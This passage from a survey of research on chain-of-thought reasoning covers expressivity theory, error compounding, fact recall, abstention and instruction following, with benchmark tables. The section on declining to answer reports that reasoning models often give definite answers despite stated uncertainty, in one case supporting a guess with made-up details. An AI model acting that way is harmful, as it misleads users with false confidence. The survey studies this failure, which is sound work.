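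They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. A few lines of reasoning on a very long input may therefore add little, at least for problems of this type.

The proof has the Transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, with one written token for each step of the machine. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ be the problems that such a machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ the problems that a Transformer can solve after writing $t$ tokens. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

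$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t^2 + n^2)$$

The left side guarantees that extra tokens buy extra computation, and the right side limits how much.

These results assume that the numbers inside the network become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. The left side also assumes that attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens) spreads evenly over some tokens and ignores the others, that each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and that the network rescales its internal values in a slightly unusual way. The claim that direct answers are weaker also depends on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept.

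Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made the arithmetic more realistic by limiting every value in the network to a fixed number of bits. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers is then even weaker when it answers directly. But if it writes $T$ tokens first, it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate, and later tokens can use it. The number of layers stays the same, though the network must be slightly wider for longer inputs.

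They also trained Transformers on four artificial tasks. One was modular addition, which a shallow network can do in parallel. The others were combining permutations (the cups problem with more objects), repeatedly squaring a number, and computing the output of a logic circuit. Theorists believe these three require sequential steps. The networks learned them with a chain of thought once they had more than a few layers, but without it they needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

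The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may not have them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas a large network may handle a problem of two or three steps within its layers. Even so, the theorems fit the pattern in the experiments, because long calculations need many dependent steps and most common-sense questions do not.

### How errors build up

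Every written step is also a chance to go wrong. If a chain has $k$ steps, each is right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, then the whole chain is right with probability $p^k$. For 20 steps,

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a chain has 20 steps, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong, an error rate of 1% per step makes 18% of the answers wrong, and a rate of 5% makes 64% wrong. For a model that gets half of the questions right when it answers directly, such a chain only helps if each step is right at least 96.6% of the time. This may partly explain why the smaller models in Wei and colleagues' experiments did worse when they reasoned.

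*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) expresses this trade-off as one inequality. It treats a chain of thought as a series of smaller questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers. For example, to work out 7 × 26, a model can calculate 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182.

Let $f$ be the model's way of answering and $g$ the correct way. Let $Q_f$ be the last small question if the model answers all the earlier ones itself, and $Q_g$ the last small question if all the earlier answers are correct. If $\ell$ measures the size of an error, the average error of the final answer is at most

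$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))\big]$$

The second term is the error that would remain if every earlier step were right. In the example, it depends on whether the model can add 140 and 42. The benefit comes from this term, because the model may have practised such sums in training even if it has never seen 7 × 26. The first term is the error added by mistakes in earlier steps. If the model writes that 7 × 6 is 48, it will go on to add 140 and 48, and its answer will be wrong even if it does that sum correctly.

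Zhang and colleagues prove that the added error can be arbitrarily large even if each of the model's answers is close to correct and its last step is perfect. Limiting this error requires the method of measuring error, the model's answers and the rule that produces the next question to all be stable, which roughly means that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. With that stability, the added error may stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially.

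A simplified calculation shows how different these cases are. Suppose each step adds a small error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the error it inherits by $a$. After $k$ steps the total is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1})$$

With 20 steps, this is just under $2\varepsilon$ if $a$ is one half, $20\varepsilon$ if $a$ is 1, and more than a million times $\varepsilon$ if $a$ is 2. A chain that checks its intermediate results behaves more like the first case, and one that builds on every earlier number without checking may behave like the last.

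### Recovering from mistakes

Models trained to reason often go back and correct themselves, so one wrong step need not ruin the answer. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied how often this happens. They took 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, some trained to reason and others ordinary instruction-tuned models, mostly from the same families. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 of their responses for mistakes and for habits such as self-correction. The recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one detected failure that still reached the right answer:

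| Test | Trained to reason | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

When GPT-4o detected no failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, the models trained to reason made logical errors in 51.1% of responses, compared with 41.4% for the others, but they recovered from them much more often. On two tests that combine images with mathematics or specialist knowledge, recovery rates were about equal, and the reasoning models did better because they made fewer mistakes.

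The recovery rate is flawed because it can count responses in which the model never detected a problem. The list of failures includes lucky guesses, in which a model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, and shortcuts that skip necessary steps. A response with either one counts as a recovery if the answer is right.

Comparing different attempts at the same problem gives better evidence that self-correction helps. Nyandwi and colleagues had the two versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. Responses that included a self-correction were right more often than responses to the same problem that didn't, by 27 percentage points for the version trained to reason and 8 for the instruction-tuned version. Problem difficulty can't explain these gaps, but a response that was already going well might also be more likely to include a successful correction.

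LogiQA2 is also the exception in accuracy, with the instruction-tuned models getting 58.4% right and the reasoning models 54.1%. The instruction-tuned models took shortcuts in 34.2% of their responses, against 20.3% for the reasoning models, and the shortcuts often worked. The researchers think they worked because quickly recognising the form of an argument helps on this test. The models were trained separately, so the difference may not come from the reasoning alone.

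However, Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when the same models answered both directly and after reasoning. On questions about arguments in ordinary prose from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, their 14 models averaged 65.9% when answering directly and 65.2% after reasoning. On FOLIO, where models judge whether a conclusion follows from premises under strict rules, the average rose from 58.1% to 64.7% with reasoning. The gain in "logic" therefore seems to come mostly from problems with explicit rules to apply.

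### Hybrid models on competition mathematics

The large gain in mathematics persists in hybrid models. Switching reasoning on added about 25 points on AIME in tests by Wang and colleagues and about 57 in tests by Zhu and colleagues, even though the models still wrote thousands of tokens with it off. These gains combine the effects of reasoning and training, because the developers trained the "on" mode to reason well on exactly this sort of problem. That doesn't matter to a user choosing a setting, but it means the figures can't show how much the same model would have gained from a prompt alone.

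### Small models that write code

Code has much in common with mathematics, because a program must follow exact rules and one wrong line can break it. Yet asking for reasoning can make a small model worse at writing it. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, put the comment "Think step by step before implementing" in front of programming problems. For the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of HumanEval problems solved was:

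| Parameters | Without the comment | With it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| 7 billion | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| 14 billion | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |

Only the loss at 1.5 billion parameters was statistically significant. That model also lost 3.6 points on MBPP, a set of 500 Python problems. It lost 2.6 points on recent competition problems, which could have been chance.

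Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that about a third of the loss came from the test's limit of 512 tokens per response. The comment lengthened the small model's responses from 227 to 339 tokens on average, and the share cut off before the code was complete rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the cut-off programs worked. Among responses that fitted within the limit, the success rate still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%.

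The wording of the request also mattered. On 82 HumanEval problems, half of the full set, the small model solved 47.6% with no comment, 34.1% when told to think step by step, and 48.8% when told to plan its solution before coding. The difference between 47.6% and 48.8% is a single program, but the large drop came only with the request to think step by step, not with other requests to think ahead.

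The comment had the opposite effect on the pretrained versions of the same models, before instruction tuning. It raised the score from 9.8% to 23.2% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 15.9% to 44.5% at 14 billion. This doesn't look like a reasoning gain, because the smaller model's responses got shorter, from 317 tokens to 253. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model treats the comment as the sort of documentation that often precedes working code.

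The results for Qwen fit Wei and colleagues' finding that most models of under 10 billion parameters got worse when they reasoned. But size doesn't fully explain them, because the comment made no significant difference to the even smaller DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. It lengthened the responses of that model's instruction-tuned version by only two tokens on average. It also matters whether a model has been trained to reason, as even Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 models were, or only prompted to, like these coding models. A small model is therefore worth testing on code both with and without reasoning, using a length limit that leaves room for the reasoning and the finished program.

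## Factual questions and the recall of stored knowledge

Three studies from early 2026 found that reasoning first helps models answer even single-step factual questions, such as "Who is the author of this novel?" Reasoning would seem to add little here, because the model either recalls the stored fact or doesn't. Sprague and colleagues found a small gain of 4.2 points on knowledge questions, which fits that expectation.

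Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three hybrid models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B) without giving them access to search. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which puts names into templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" They chose templates with so many possible answers that guessing would rarely work. With reasoning on, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy rose from 20.6% to about 28% on the first set and from 45.7% to about 57% on the second. (The figures with reasoning leave out 25 and 39 questions.)

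The researchers were more interested in which answers a model could reach at all, so they sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that question is 2%, but its pass@100 is about 87%. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. Reasoning brought out correct answers that the model hardly ever gave directly, but this is less useful to someone who sees only one answer or can't tell which of 100 is right.

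To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over all values of $k$, giving larger values more weight:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{on}_k - \text{off}_k}{\text{off}_k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

Here $\text{on}_k$ and $\text{off}_k$ are pass@k with reasoning on and off. Weaker models had a higher $\Omega$, and the researchers conclude that these models store more knowledge that they can't reach directly. They may be right, but $\Omega$ is a relative measure, so it also favours models with low initial scores. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% improvement, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as only 20%.

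Reasoning helped even on the SimpleQA-Verified questions that need only one fact, which make up about 90% of the set, so breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain. The dataset labels the questions that need several steps, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on those than on the simple ones, though there were too few of them for precise estimates.

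### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these two cases for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested whether a model had stored (or "encoded") facts such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each fact, they gave the model the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. The model answered each version eight times without reasoning. The fact counted as stored if most of the answers to either version were right.

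To test recall, they took the article away and asked four questions. Two asked for the club given the band, in different words, and two reversed the fact and asked for the band given the club. A model had to get most of its answers right on all four. Here are the results for four of the models, as percentages of facts:

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled in either mode |
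|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The definitions make some gap between storage and recall likely, because passing one of two tests is enough to show storage, while recall requires passing all four. Still, the main pattern held when Calderon and colleagues varied the share of answers that had to be right.

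Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning mainly worked by deducing answers from other knowledge, it should have helped more with missing facts. The recovery figures slightly overstate the net benefit because reasoning also made the models lose some facts they could recall directly.

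Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Calderon and colleagues used page views to separate popular facts from rare ones. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of these stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning added 12 points in the first case and 19 in the second, which nearly closed the gap.

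### How related facts may help

Gekhman and colleagues noticed that the chains of thought for simple questions mostly contained candidate answers, facts related to the topic and plans to search (which the model couldn't carry out), and rarely contained deductions. They suggest that writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. They compare this to a theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

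They tested the idea on Gemini-2.5-Flash in four steps:

1. Another model extracted the facts from each chain of thought.
2. It removed anything that merely repeated the question.
3. It removed any statement that gave away the correct answer or the answer the model had settled on.
4. Gemini-2.5-Flash then answered the question with reasoning off and the remaining facts in the prompt.

This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. A meaningless sentence repeated to the same length helped much less, so the content of the facts mattered.

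In one example, researchers asked a model to name the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name when it answered directly. Its chain of thought listed all ten kings, and the researchers removed the statement that identified the tenth. When they put the rest of the list in the prompt and turned reasoning off, the model correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king. Priming may not explain the whole effect, however, because a numbered list of nine kings also helps the model keep count.

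The extracted facts could still mention the right answer without saying that it answered the question. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers also removed every fact that mentioned the right answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler. This is good evidence that related facts improve recall, though it doesn't show that the network uses anything like human memory. The facts also don't explain the whole gain, since meaningless text in place of the reasoning improved recall somewhat too.

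### Training a model to recall

Developers usually train models to reason on mathematics and code, so the habits the models learn may not be best for recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) examined whether models could recall facts better, using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

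Forcing three open reasoning models to leave their reasoning empty lowered their accuracy by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 24.6% on Natural Questions, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than a point on each. Some of the loss may come from forcing the models to answer in a way they had not learned, as in the tests of hybrid models with empty reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to the normal prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across four models. The same phrase lowered the three open models' scores on competition mathematics, which suggests that their default reasoning was already suited to mathematics but not to recall.

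Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1. An answer that exactly matched the reference earned 1 point, and one that merely contained it earned half a point. The model also lost a tenth of a point if it put the answer in the wrong format. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
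| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The SimpleQA change was not statistically significant. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate its own successful chains of thought, which raised its TriviaQA score to only 63.8%.

As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, these figures show the effect of training, not a reasoning gain. It's also unclear whether the reasoning improved. The average chain of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and when Ma and Hewitt read the chains, they often found that the trained model just wrote the right answer sooner. It may have learned to retrieve facts better or to choose better among its first guesses. Ma and Hewitt think these explanations are hard to separate.

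### When the reasoning contains invented facts

If related facts can lead a model to the right answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues audited the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's chains of thought, 100 for each question, using a copy of the model that could search the web. They set aside chains that contained no facts or whose facts the checker could not settle. The share of the remaining chains that ended in a correct answer was:

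| Question set | Every fact correct | At least one fact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps partly reflect difficulty, because a model that knows little about a topic is more likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought with and without a wrong fact for the same question, using only questions that had at least ten chains of each kind and both right and wrong answers. They plotted accuracy after chains with a wrong fact against accuracy after chains without one. A slope of 1 would have meant no difference, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. The link between wrong facts and wrong answers remained, though it looks much weaker than in the pooled figures.

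Even this comparison doesn't prove that the invented fact caused the wrong answer, because an earlier mistake in the same attempt might have led to both. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise identical chain would be a more direct test. The audit also relied on an automatic checker that counted a fact as wrong if it found no evidence for it, so it may have marked some obscure but true facts as wrong. The researchers checked 20 of its results by hand and agreed with all of them.

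In a simulation, selecting only reasoning chains with correct facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking those facts required web search, and a user with web search could look up the answer directly, so the result is more useful for guiding training than for answering questions.

### Answering when it should decline

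Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure for factual questions. A model scores zero whether it declines to answer or gives a false answer, but the false answer may do more harm.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, counted right, wrong and declined answers separately on 800 SimpleQA questions. They told most of the models to answer only if sure. The last column below is calculated from their figures. Each cell gives the percentage with reasoning off (or minimal), then on:

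| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8 → 9 |

Reasoning reduced wrong answers for four of the six models and increased them for two. GPT-5 got more questions right and fewer wrong. The two Qwen models recalled no more with reasoning than without it, but declined to answer far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 70.5% of the questions with reasoning, up from 41.7% without it, and its attempts were hardly more reliable, so it gave many more right answers and many more wrong ones. Claude's result is harder to interpret because its prompts differed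 between the two modes and neither told it to decline when unsure.

Once reasoning was on, making it longer did not consistently help the 14 models in the main study, and several gave more wrong answers. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to high reasoning effort, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one example, the model went from "maybe in 2005" in its chain of thought to being fairly sure of 2005, citing details it had made up.

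Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a result from information theory. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response to a given question. If $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

$$I(A;\hat{R}) \le I(A;\hat{p})$$

Without an outside source, reasoning can only use information already in the weights. It can help the model recall a fact it has stored but failed to retrieve, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests. If training left no information about the fact, the model can't do better than guessing, however long it reasons. The inequality limits how many answers can be right, but it doesn't determine whether the model will guess or decline to answer.

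Declining is also the right response when a question has no definite answer or leaves out something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 such questions in *AbstentionBench* and compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning models were worse at declining, by 24% on average, and they also had this problem on mathematics questions with missing information. They often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but then gave definite final answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at declining than their instruction-tuned versions, and that they produced chains of thought at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable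 ones.

These comparisons are between differently trained models, so the training may be at fault rather than reasoning before the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to sound definite. In support, they found that Tülu 3, an open model, got worse at declining to answer after its final stage of training, which used such rewards. A prompt describing when not to answer helped both the reasoning and the instruction-tuned models.

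### Why earlier tests found so little

Part of the disagreement with Sprague and colleagues comes from what the researchers measured. Pass@k and the share of "lost" facts recovered make the benefit look large. On single answers, the gains were about 7 and 11 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 6.9 points on average for Ma and Hewitt's models. These gains are closer to Sprague and colleagues' 4.2 points, much of which came from questions involving mathematics.

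The format of the questions may explain some of the remaining difference. Sprague and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer among the options. Calderon and colleagues' models generally did worse on reversed facts when they had to produce the answer, but not when they had to choose it from four options. For 9 of the 13 models, the reversed questions were easier in that format. Options therefore seem to make recall less difficult, which would leave less room for reasoning to help. Calderon and colleagues measured the effect of the options, but the idea that it explains the smaller gain from reasoning is still conjecture.

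The kind of reasoning may also matter. Sprague and colleagues studied prompted reasoning, and in Calderon and colleagues' study, the Gemma3 models and GPT-4.1 also reasoned only when prompted. Prompting made the larger Gemma3 models more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all of them right. More varied answers would have this effect even if recall had not improved. Models with trained reasoning improved on both measures, which greater variety can't explain. GPT-4.1 also improved modestly on both, so prompting can sometimes help. The models also differ in size and training data, and the researchers call the pattern "suggestive but not conclusive". Testing one hybrid model on the same facts, with open and multiple-choice questions and with prompted and trained reasoning, would help separate the effect of question format from that of the kind of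 reasoning.

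## Tasks on which reasoning does not help or lowers accuracy

Reasoning before the answer lowers accuracy on some tasks that look much easier than mathematics, such as writing a reply without commas or recognising a palindrome.

### Following exact instructions

Users often set conditions for a reply, such as a word limit or a required format. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested whether reasoning helps models meet them. They used two sets of requests. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three conditions that a program can check. ComplexBench has 1,150 requests with conditions that build on one another, so a reply that fails one condition also fails any that depend on it. Each model answered once as usual and once after a prompt to think step by step about the conditions. The scores show the percentage of conditions met:

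| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 76.9 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

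Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of the 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. Llama-3.1-70B lost 8.3 points on IFEval despite its size, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 lost less than a point, which could easily be chance. Trained reasoning also made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 below it on ComplexBench, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than a point on each benchmark with its built-in reasoning on. The large losses come from prompted reasoning, mostly in models from 2024, and may not apply to current models.

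Li and colleagues read the replies and found that reasoning helped with formats and with rules that go against normal writing habits. In one case, the user asked for a cover letter that ended with an exact phrase and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it wrote in its reasoning that nothing could follow the phrase, and left the full stop out.

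Reasoning made replies worse when the model planned the content but neglected simple conditions, such as a word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as a translation in a reply that had to be in one language. For example, one user asked for a hotel advertisement without commas and asked the model to repeat the request first. Claude repeated only the description of the advertisement when it answered directly, but after reasoning it also copied the sentence asking for the repetition. That sentence contained a comma, so the reply failed.

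Some of the measured loss may come from the scoring rather than the reasoning. In another example, Claude reasoned and then wrote an Italian haiku that met every condition, including a ban on commas, but it lost the point because its reasoning contained commas. Li and colleagues state that they scored only the answers, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### Attention to the conditions

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the conditions. Attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let $C$ be the tokens in the request that state the conditions, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ while the model writes token $t$. The researchers calculated the average weight on the conditions:

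$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

They averaged the weight given to the conditions over the tokens of the answer and compared answers written with and without reasoning. In most cases, the weight was lower after reasoning. On average, it dropped more where reasoning lowered the score than where it raised it, especially in the early and middle layers.

Attention to the conditions should drop somewhat even if the model has lost no information about them, because a chain of thought adds many tokens that share the same total weight. The chain may also restate the conditions, and the model can then attend to the copy. The larger drop in cases where the model failed is better evidence that the extra text crowds out the conditions, but it is only a correlation, and the published layer-by-layer comparisons come from models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. If crowding out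 were the cause, longer chains should also do more harm, but the correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on the score ranged from −0.18 to 0.23 across models, with no consistent direction.

### Attempts to prevent the loss

The researchers then tried four remedies. They added corrected examples to the prompt, had the model review its own answer, let the model decide from the request whether to reason, or let a separately trained classifier decide. Here are the results on IFEval for three models:

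| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.2 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning | 59.0 | 57.7 | 90.2 |
| Reasoning with corrected examples | 36.8 | 63.4 | 89.3 |
| Reasoning, then review | 65.1 | 74.3 | 92.1 |
| Model decides whether to reason | 59.0 | 59.7 | 90.4 |
| Classifier decides whether to reason | 69.7 | 68.8 | 90.4 |

Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy, because it improved on reasoning on every prompt for nearly every model. However, simply turning reasoning off gave higher IFEval scores than the classifier for 11 of the 14 models. This comparison is slightly inexact, because the researchers trained each classifier on half of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

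Reasoning and then reviewing the answer did better than answering directly for 7 of the 14 models on IFEval, but on ComplexBench it scored below reasoning without review for 10 of the 14. The review also requires a second reply, and the researchers did not test whether reviewing a direct answer would have done as well. When the models decided for themselves whether to reason, they chose to reason too often.

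### Instructions with stated priorities

Reasoning can help a model follow instructions when the difficulty is in choosing between them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five different ways to capitalise the same name. In one experiment, they gave each instruction a priority from 1 to 6 and told the model that the lower number wins. Some of the results for the Qwen models, as percentages of replies that obeyed the priorities, were:

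| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 75.7 | 95.4 |

Reasoning helped every Qwen3 model from 4 billion parameters up and every Qwen3.5 model from 2 billion up. The percentages leave out replies that followed none of the competing instructions, which makes the models look more reliable than they are. When Laddha and colleagues counted such replies as failures in a test with only two priorities, the score of Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning fell from 98.5% to 87.1%. The sampling settings also differed between runs with and without reasoning, which could account for some of the difference in results.

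The contrast with IFEval makes sense if the two tests require different things. To obey a priority, a model compares a few numbers and picks an instruction, which it can do in a short chain of thought. A ban on commas applies to every sentence of the reply, so following it is harder than deciding to follow it. But the studies also differ in their models and the kind of reasoning, since the Qwen models had learned to reason and most of Li and colleagues' models reasoned only when prompted.

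Reasoning had a less consistent effect when models weren't told which instruction took priority. Laddha and colleagues put one instruction in the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, and a conflicting one later in the conversation. With reasoning, models followed the system instruction over the later one more often at four of the five Qwen3 sizes, but less often at five of the seven Qwen3.5 sizes. Only two of those five decreases held up on both halves of the test scenarios. At most 2.9% of replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so users would rarely notice that the model had ignored an instruction.

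### Working out a hidden rule

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had models infer rules from examples, whereas the experiments above gave them the rule. It used invented variants of chess, Texas Hold'em, blackjack and a dice game that mixed ordinary rules with special ones. In chess, the model saw a short record of legal moves and had to say how each piece moved. One special piece moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged three times whether the model's rule matched the real one, and the majority verdict counted.

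Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On the special rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the four non-reasoning models in every game. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

These were different models, so the gap does not measure the effect of reasoning alone. The researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with the far larger DeepSeek-V3, and Grok-3-Mini with Grok-2. OpenAI's o3 also did badly, and size is a less convincing explanation for its result.

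To explain how reasoning could do harm, Jin and colleagues treat it as a series of small questions. After answering each one, the model adjusts its current estimate of the solution. If $e_k$ is the error in that estimate after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$, between −1 and 1, measures how relevant the question is, $\gamma_k$ is how far the model moves its estimate, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the random error in its answer. As in Zhang and colleagues' account of how errors build up, a step can shrink or enlarge the error from earlier steps, but here that depends on the question. If $\gamma_k$ is 0.5, a perfectly relevant question ($\alpha_k = 1$) halves the earlier error, and a misleading one with $\alpha_k = -0.5$ increases it by a quarter. The model can also stop too early or too late. The formula assumes that a model approaches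 a rule gradually, but a model may suddenly find the right rule or never consider it.

Two people reviewed each failed chain of thought from three of the reasoning models. Depending on the model and game, 79% to 95% of the failures came from answering a sub-question wrongly, rather than from asking the wrong question or stopping at the wrong time. The most common mistake, in 40% to 61% of failures, was using arithmetic where it didn't apply, for example by treating the suits of cards as numbers. Other chains generalised from too few moves or invented a rule that nothing in the record supported.

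Jin and colleagues then gave the reasoning models a template for proposing and checking rules, worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With all three, the reasoning models got more special rules right and beat the ordinary models in most games. This suggests that the problem was how the models reasoned, not reasoning itself, and it fits Ma and Hewitt's finding that some models' default reasoning suited mathematics better than recall. But the ordinary models did not get the template or the examples, so the final comparison is biased towards the reasoning models.

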